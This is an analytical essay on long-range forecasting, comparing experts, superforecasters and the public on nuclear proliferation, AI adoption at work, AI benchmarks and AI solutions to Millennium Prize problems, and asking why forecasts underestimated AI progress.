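Averaging explains part of why the experts look almost perfectly consistent and the non-experts look careless. The non-experts disagreed much more about the first ten years. Suppose half of them had said 0 percent for that period and the other half 26 percent, and all had compounded correctly. Their average for 100 years would have been 48 percent, not far above the 42 percent they gave.

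The same thing can happen within one person's forecast. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a country has a secret weapons programme. If it does, she puts the chance of a test within five years at 40 percent, and if it doesn't, at zero. Her forecasts should be 20 percent for five years, 32 for ten and 46 for 25. Compounding the 20 percent would give 67 percent for 25 years, but she is right to raise her forecast more slowly, because every year without a test is evidence that there is no programme. Someone who saw only her answers might wrongly accuse her of neglecting time. The rule is a good check on a forecaster who is sure of the yearly risk, but few people are that sure about AI.

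### What sceptics and defenders make of the result

Sceptics of long-range forecasting think that tiny events can change the course of history and that nobody can measure those events well enough to predict their effects. They attribute apparent successes to luck. Defenders, whom Tetlock calls meliorists, expect some parts of the world, though not all, to stay predictable for decades because other forces push them back towards where they were.

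The sceptics' best argument is that the choice of questions favoured the forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters "a fighting chance", and that the period was fairly calm. Nobody would have done well if asked who would be US president in 25 years. Expertise also didn't help on questions about borders, which were roughly half the total.

The researchers say the experts' advantage held when they counted only the hard cases. This responds to the objection that many of the nuclear questions were easy, since non-experts could also rule out Sweden. One of the researchers' definitions of a hard case includes only the three countries that did go nuclear, which is a poor test because it rewards anyone who predicted more proliferation. A broader definition that adds Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria is more convincing. The experts had given Iran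 a 52 percent chance of going nuclear within 25 years, and the researchers concede in their reply that if every case had been that close, expertise would have been worth almost nothing.

The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a bomb, the experts' lead would have grown slightly. They would still have led even if Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had built bombs too. If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the generalists on that question, because the experts had given war a lower probability.

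Defenders still need to explain why expertise helped in forecasting nuclear weapons but not border changes. Hurried working conditions can't explain the difference, since they applied to both subjects. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, in a commentary that Tetlock and his coauthors discuss, suggests that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Building a nuclear weapon requires specific materials and skills, while borders change for many different reasons. Poast (2023), in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, likewise argues that non-experts overestimate how easy it is to develop a nuclear weapon.

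Poast also objects that a good theory makes conditional predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so the continued peace among Western European powers doesn't show he was wrong. Many AI forecasts are also conditional, on there being "no slowdown".

To keep both sides from repeating the same arguments, Tetlock and colleagues propose that they design a new study together and write down what they expect. Sceptics might predict that expertise has an effect size of 0 beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and defenders might predict 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The sceptics have more to lose because their prediction is bolder. If both predictions follow normal distributions, finding the proliferation experts' advantage of 0.4 again would favour the defenders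 by about 800 to 1, while finding no effect would favour the sceptics by less than 4 to 1.

The existing result shows only that some people could rank countries by risk 25 years ahead when they understood what drove the risk, not that they could have predicted the year North Korea would test a bomb.

### Which AI quantities are slow?

AI's benchmark scores can change within weeks, but its use at work changes much more slowly because companies have to buy the systems, change how they work and persuade their staff to use them. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) suggests that understanding why some workers adopt AI and others don't may matter as much as understanding what it can do.

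LEAP's median expert predicted in 2025 that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of US work hours by 2030, compared with 4.1 percent in late 2024. A quarter of the experts expected 9 percent or less, and another quarter expected 30 percent or more. The public's median forecast was 10 percent. The market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* also lists the panel's forecasts of 4 percent for 2025 and 8 percent for 2027.

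The newest figures fit this path so far. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026) reports that the share had reached 6.3 percent by the second quarter of 2026. It will be about 19 percent at the end of 2030 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate, or about 12 percent if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each year. So nearly two years of data aren't enough to tell whether the experts or the public will be closer.

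The panelists saw the old baseline of 2 percent, so their answer of 18 percent meant ninefold growth. The same growth from the corrected baseline would give 37 percent. We can't tell whether they were thinking about the final level or the growth.

Other surveys of AI at work give very different figures. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) counts people who have used AI for any of 11 tasks at work. Gallup asks how often people use it, as reported in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). The table shows results from the first half of 2026.

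| Measure of AI use at work | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who have used AI for at least one of 11 tasks | 55% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| Workers who use AI in their jobs | 52% | Semafor |
| Workers who used generative AI in the past week | 39.2% | The FRED Blog |
| Workers who use AI daily | 15% | Semafor |
| Work hours with help from generative AI | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | 2.2% | The FRED Blog |

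A long-range question about adoption should name a second source in case the first survey ends. Open Philanthropy reports that researchers trying to check a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000 found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

AI's electricity use changes slowly because power stations and data centres take years to build. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expects AI to use 7 percent of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1 percent, and 12 percent in 2040. The share would double nearly three times by 2030 but less than once in the following decade. Growth has to slow at some point, because a share that kept rising sevenfold every five or six years would reach 100 percent before 2040. The forecast for 2040 depends mostly on when the slowdown begins.

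The number of jobs and the size of the economy usually change slowly too. LEAP's median expert predicted that white-collar jobs would grow by 2 percent from January 2025 to the end of 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the recent trend continued. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected economic growth to stay near its past rate, and their reasons included delays in adoption and historical base rates.

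A law can stay the same for years and then change in a single vote. "No change by next year" is usually a good forecast for any particular law, but being right about it several years in a row is little evidence that a forecaster can predict when the law will change.

### How a slow quantity can hide a jump

North Korea's official nuclear status stayed the same for 18 years after the first forecasts, then changed in a day in 2006. Anyone watching only the status would have had no warning, but the experts were watching the weapons programme behind it. In 1997 one of them wrote that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away from a bomb, and its first test came nine years later.

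Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions might capture most of what such experts do: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is under threat, whether allies could reassure it, and whether sanctions, aid or military strikes could make it stop.

The equivalent for AI is to watch the conditions for adoption as well as adoption itself. Suppose a company will hand over a ten-step job only if AI finishes it correctly at least 90 percent of the time. If AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it finishes 35 percent of the jobs correctly. At 95 percent per step it finishes 60 percent correctly, at 98 percent it finishes 82 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 90 percent. If AI moves up one of these levels each year, the company's use of it will be zero for three years and then jump in the fourth, even though the technology improved every year.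 National adoption could jump as well if many companies have similar requirements, but it will rise gradually if their requirements differ widely.

An average can also hide a jump in one group. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026) shows that in science occupations the share of hours with AI help rose from 3.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7 percent two quarters later, then fell to 10.1 percent. These numbers are probably noisy, because few of the people surveyed are scientists. But even if the whole rise was real, a group that works 1 percent of all hours would have moved the national average by only about a tenth of a point. The figure for science occupations is therefore more useful than the national average for forecasting when AI will do scientific research.

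The measure can even fall as AI does more of the work. Suppose a team works 100 hours a week, 20 of them with AI. If AI then takes over 10 of those 20 hours completely, people work 90 hours, 10 of them with AI, and the share falls from 20 to 11 percent. This effect may already matter, because in Epoch AI's July 2026 survey of 1,106 US workers, one in five said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

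Assuming a constant hazard is risky for the same reason, because a long quiet period then counts as evidence that the next few years will be quiet too. Tetlock and colleagues note that the best forecasters in their study stayed closest to the compounding rule, so their accuracy might suffer most if the underlying risk suddenly changed.

Suppose one forecaster gives an AI milestone a 2 percent chance of arriving each year, while another starts at 2 percent but expects the yearly chance to double every two years as AI improves. Their cumulative forecasts are 10 and 21 percent after five years, and 18 and 83 percent after ten. Yet three years without the milestone would favour the first forecaster by only 1.03 to 1. The milestone might well have arrived by the time the outcome could show who was right, so forecasters have to choose between the two curves using evidence about what drives the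 yearly chance.

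## Whether forecasting skill carries over to unprecedented events

If the outcome will come too late to show whose forecast was right, a planner can fall back on track records and trust the people who have been most accurate in the past. For AI dates, that would mean adopting the superforecasters' median year. The argument has four premises:

1. Superforecasters succeed through skill, not luck.
2. The skill is general, so people who forecast elections and wars well will also forecast technology well.
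3. Questions about when AI will reach a milestone call on that skill.
4. No other group has a better record.

The first premise is the easiest to defend. Most superforecasters earned the title in the IARPA tournament, and too many of them kept it the next year for luck alone to explain. According to Murphy and colleagues, the rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But all this evidence comes from questions about world politics, the subject on which most of them earned the title.

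### What happened in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether the skill is general. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results.

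Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. This is good evidence for a general forecasting skill, because the superforecasters were chosen for their forecasts of world politics. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

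But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between any two groups in the tournament. Still, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-changing quantities whose trends continued, which left little room for skilled forecasters to do better.

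On AI, much more changed. The table gives the probability each group had put on what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
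| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, and if they amount to a single result, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts.

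The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a habit of expecting a lot from the technology they study more than their knowledge of it. The superforecasters' overall score also combines errors in opposite directions, so it is a poor guide to how far to trust them on any one technology.

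### Short-range accuracy and long-range views

The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The median expert had given human extinction by 2100 a 6 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, so the participants' records so far give no reason to prefer either figure.

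Noise could still hide a real link. With only 38 questions, many of them related, each person's score depends heavily on luck. Suppose skill accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores, and the true correlation between skill and long-range views is 0.3. The expected correlation between scores and views is then 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. Among 169 people, a correlation that small is hard to tell from zero.

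Other ways of picking the best forecasters would have favoured particular views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who best predicted what the others would say gave lower estimates of every risk. But a commenter on the announcement, who admitted the sample was tiny, pointed out that several forecasters who had done unusually well in a separate yearly contest thought AI was more dangerous than the average superforecaster did. Still, trusting the people with the best record is a poor rule if the answer depends on which record is used.

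These views were about danger, and someone could be accurate about dates without being accurate about extinction. Nobody has yet been able to test whether forecasting skill carries over to dates of AGI.

### Which AI questions call on the skill

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains how he approached two of its questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The first was what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. He checked what counted as ride-hailing, whether the industry's definition of a driverless car had been stable, and whether Waymo's competitors would publish comparable figures. The share was 0.27 percent in late 2024. He forecast 2.2 percent for 2027 and 17.3 percent for 2030, the figures that result from doubling that share every year.

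LEAP's median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027. Mayland suspects that the experts paid less attention to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city. The question hasn't resolved, but its clear definition, base rate and measured trend suit the habits that scored well in the tournaments.

Forecasters have much less to work with on a question about AGI. Mayland's second question, on the Millennium Prize Problems, falls between the two. Because a yes depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, Mayland read its rules and found that it won't recognise a solution until at least two years after publication. A yes by the end of 2027 therefore required someone to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland gave that a 2 percent chance, while the median expert gave it 10 percent.

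Careful reading could settle the 2027 question, but the later dates depended on how good AI would become at mathematics. Mayland gave a 40 percent chance by 2030 and 80 percent by 2040. He said the biggest influence on his forecast was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. To decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating, Mayland had to judge people as much as technology.

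### The Millennium Prize forecasts

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. The three groups gave similar forecasts. For 2030, the median was 20.4 percent among experts and 20.5 percent among superforecasters. But the experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50 percent chance, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less.

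Others made forecasts about the same problems. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Astral Codex Ten and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* report later forecasts by people with strong forecasting records. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) sets a harder test because it requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

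| Forecasters | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP's median expert | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Top human and AI forecasters | Summer 2026 | 5% by the end of 2026 |
| Superforecasters | 2026 | 10% for any further problem by the end of 2026 |
| Metaculus (17 people) | Mid-2026 | Median of December 2035 |

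On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal AI system had solved the problem by proving that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Levent Alpoge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the next day that the proof was correct, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

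LEAP's forecasts may still score well. The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as a no, because neither proof can complete the two-year wait in time. Mayland's 2 percent and the experts' 10 percent would then both receive very small Brier penalties. Mayland had read the rules, but a forecaster who said 2 percent because she thought AI incapable of original mathematics would get the same score.

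The answer for 2030 is also open. If a journal publishes one of the proofs in 2027, the institute could recognise it in 2029. But the institute recognised the only earlier solution, to the Poincaré conjecture, seven years after it was published, and the same delay would push recognition to 2034. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that its rules date from "a pre-AI era". International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

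Mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, the panel of specialists who must judge whether AI was necessary might decide that this problem didn't need it, although that wouldn't affect the fluid problem.

The forecasts for 2026 are harder to excuse, provided they were about the mathematics and not the institute's decision. The AI researchers' median of 2054, which was 28 years too late, is also harder to excuse.

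### Does anyone have a better record on AI?

Experts, the obvious alternative to superforecasters, have a mixed record on AI. They did better than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. In 2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters expected too little progress and that experts expected even less. Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023.

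The experts in the 2022 tournament may also have been unusual. Another commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suggested that those who stayed were more open to unusual ideas. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Experts from a different background might not have done as well on the AI questions.

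Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He found that all of them had underestimated it, superforecasters and the public more than experts. In 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, but it scored 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

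Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies came closest. By his account they were slightly too optimistic, and a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done fairly well. They had also seen models that the public hadn't. But they rarely give probabilities or resolution criteria, so nobody can score them as they would a tournament forecaster. It is also easy to remember the leader who was right about mathematics and forget the ones whose predictions failed. Their best-known forecast, of human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, is still unresolved.

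AI forecasting systems are another possible alternative to superforecasters, but they too have underestimated AI progress. No group has a long, properly scored record of forecasting AI that is clearly better than the superforecasters'. The lack of a better alternative is a much weaker reason to trust superforecasters than a good record of their own would be.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

One possible cause is the choice of reference class. Many LEAP panelists who gave low forecasts pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in the 25 years since the institute announced the prizes. A rate of one in 25 years gives about an 18 percent chance of another solution within five years, close to the panel's median for 2030. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prizes, about a hundred years old on average. One solution to seven problems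 over a century is a rate of one per 700 problem-years, which gives about a 4 percent chance of solving at least one of the six remaining problems within five years.

Both calculations use the record of human mathematicians, so neither can be used to predict when a machine will overtake humans. Priors for AGI based on past research projects have the same problem. In most fields, people forecast well by adjusting a base rate slightly and badly by reasoning from one big idea. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI may reverse this ranking, and that a big idea such as scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, may have worked better.

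The right big idea is much easier to pick in hindsight. Someone who decided in 2022 that technology always beats cautious forecasts would have predicted the Olympiad result well but the price of hydrogen very badly.

A simpler explanation for the benchmark misses is that forecasters gave too little weight to recent trends. Todd says his early forecasts fell about halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because he didn't know whether the faster one would last. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can be as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20. If a score rises from 2 to 4 percent in six months, someone who expects it to gain two more points every six months will predict 12 percent two years later, but it will reach 64 percent if it keeps doubling.

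This explanation works less well for the Millennium problems. AI had solved none of them, so there was no trend to extrapolate. A forecaster could extrapolate scores on FrontierMath, but then had to guess how much harder it is to find a new proof than to solve a problem with a known answer. Todd expected a large difference in difficulty, and in 2025 he gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

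Lack of subject knowledge doesn't explain these misses well either, because specialists were just as surprised. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Brian Conrey, a specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he "really did not see this coming at all", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

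Knowing what AI companies were working on might have helped more. LEAP panelists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away. OpenAI, a rival of his company, announced the first one after 20 months, so he was nearly right about the timing. Panelists with low forecasts mostly didn't mention his remark or dismissed it as company talk. Most company announcements do deserve some suspicion, because a forecaster who believed all of them would often be wrong.

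The last explanation is bad luck. AI's abilities tend to improve together, so one unexpectedly fast period could make many forecasts wrong at once. If the superforecasters' four AI probabilities in 2022 had been right and the questions independent, the chance of all four outcomes would have been about 1 in 32,000. If the questions were as closely linked as possible, the chance would have been 2.3 percent, the probability they gave the least likely outcome. Correlation therefore makes the miss much weaker evidence against their skill, but the result would still have been very unlucky.

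Bad luck is a less plausible explanation for forecasters' errors if they underestimate progress every year. Good forecasters update on each surprise, so they should be about as likely to overestimate progress next time as to underestimate it. Suppose that unbiased forecasters underestimate progress in half of all years and biased ones in 90 percent. Five underestimates in a row would favour bias by 0.9⁵ ÷ 0.5⁵, or about 19 to 1. If one of the five were an overestimate, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1. The record includes successes as well as failures, since the median forecasts in the AI Digest survey were mostly close to the actual benchmark scores for 2025. But the survey's respondents were mainly people who follow AI, so their success doesn't show that superforecasters have corrected their own errors.

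How forecasters should respond to their past errors depends on the cause. If they have been unlucky, they should change nothing and expect their errors to even out. If they give recent trends too little weight, they should move their forecasts of benchmarks earlier, but they still wouldn't know how much to move a date for AGI.

### The case for the forecasters

Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, and the evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI progress comes mainly from four of them. A similar number of questions about clean technology would have led to the opposite conclusion, that they overestimated progress.

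The tournament also froze its forecasts in October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the contests on world politics, superforecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked, and they were much more accurate in a question's last week than in its first. It is therefore hardly fair to judge them in 2025 by their 2022 forecasts. But planners need good forecasts years before the event, and a forecaster who corrects a date only when AI has nearly reached the milestone gives them little warning. The 5 percent forecast for a Millennium problem was also only months old when OpenAI announced its solution.

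Superforecasters have done better on AI's slower effects. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large change in economic growth or employment by now. LEAP's panel expected AI to assist with 4 percent of US work hours by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent. That forecast was too low, but by much less than the FrontierMath forecasts. Superforecasters may therefore be more worth listening to on when AI will change most people's work than on when it will first be able to do that work.

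Forecasters have also changed their minds. LEAP asked in 2025, and again nine months later, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

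| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved furthest and closed about half the gap with the experts. The level they most often chose as likeliest rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. They now also give slightly earlier dates than the experts for AGI and for AI that can reliably complete eight-hour tasks. Across the whole panel, however, 74 percent of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent moved up more than one level and 11 percent moved down more than one level.

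The revision shows that superforecasters respond to evidence, which is a large part of their skill, but not that their new estimates are right, and LEAP won't score the question. If superforecasters had good reason in 2025 to expect that they would later raise their estimates, they should have raised them then. One increase could reflect a surprising year, but if estimates also rise in the next two surveys, readers would have good reason to add their own correction to the published dates.

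More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom affirms by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does affirm it, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.
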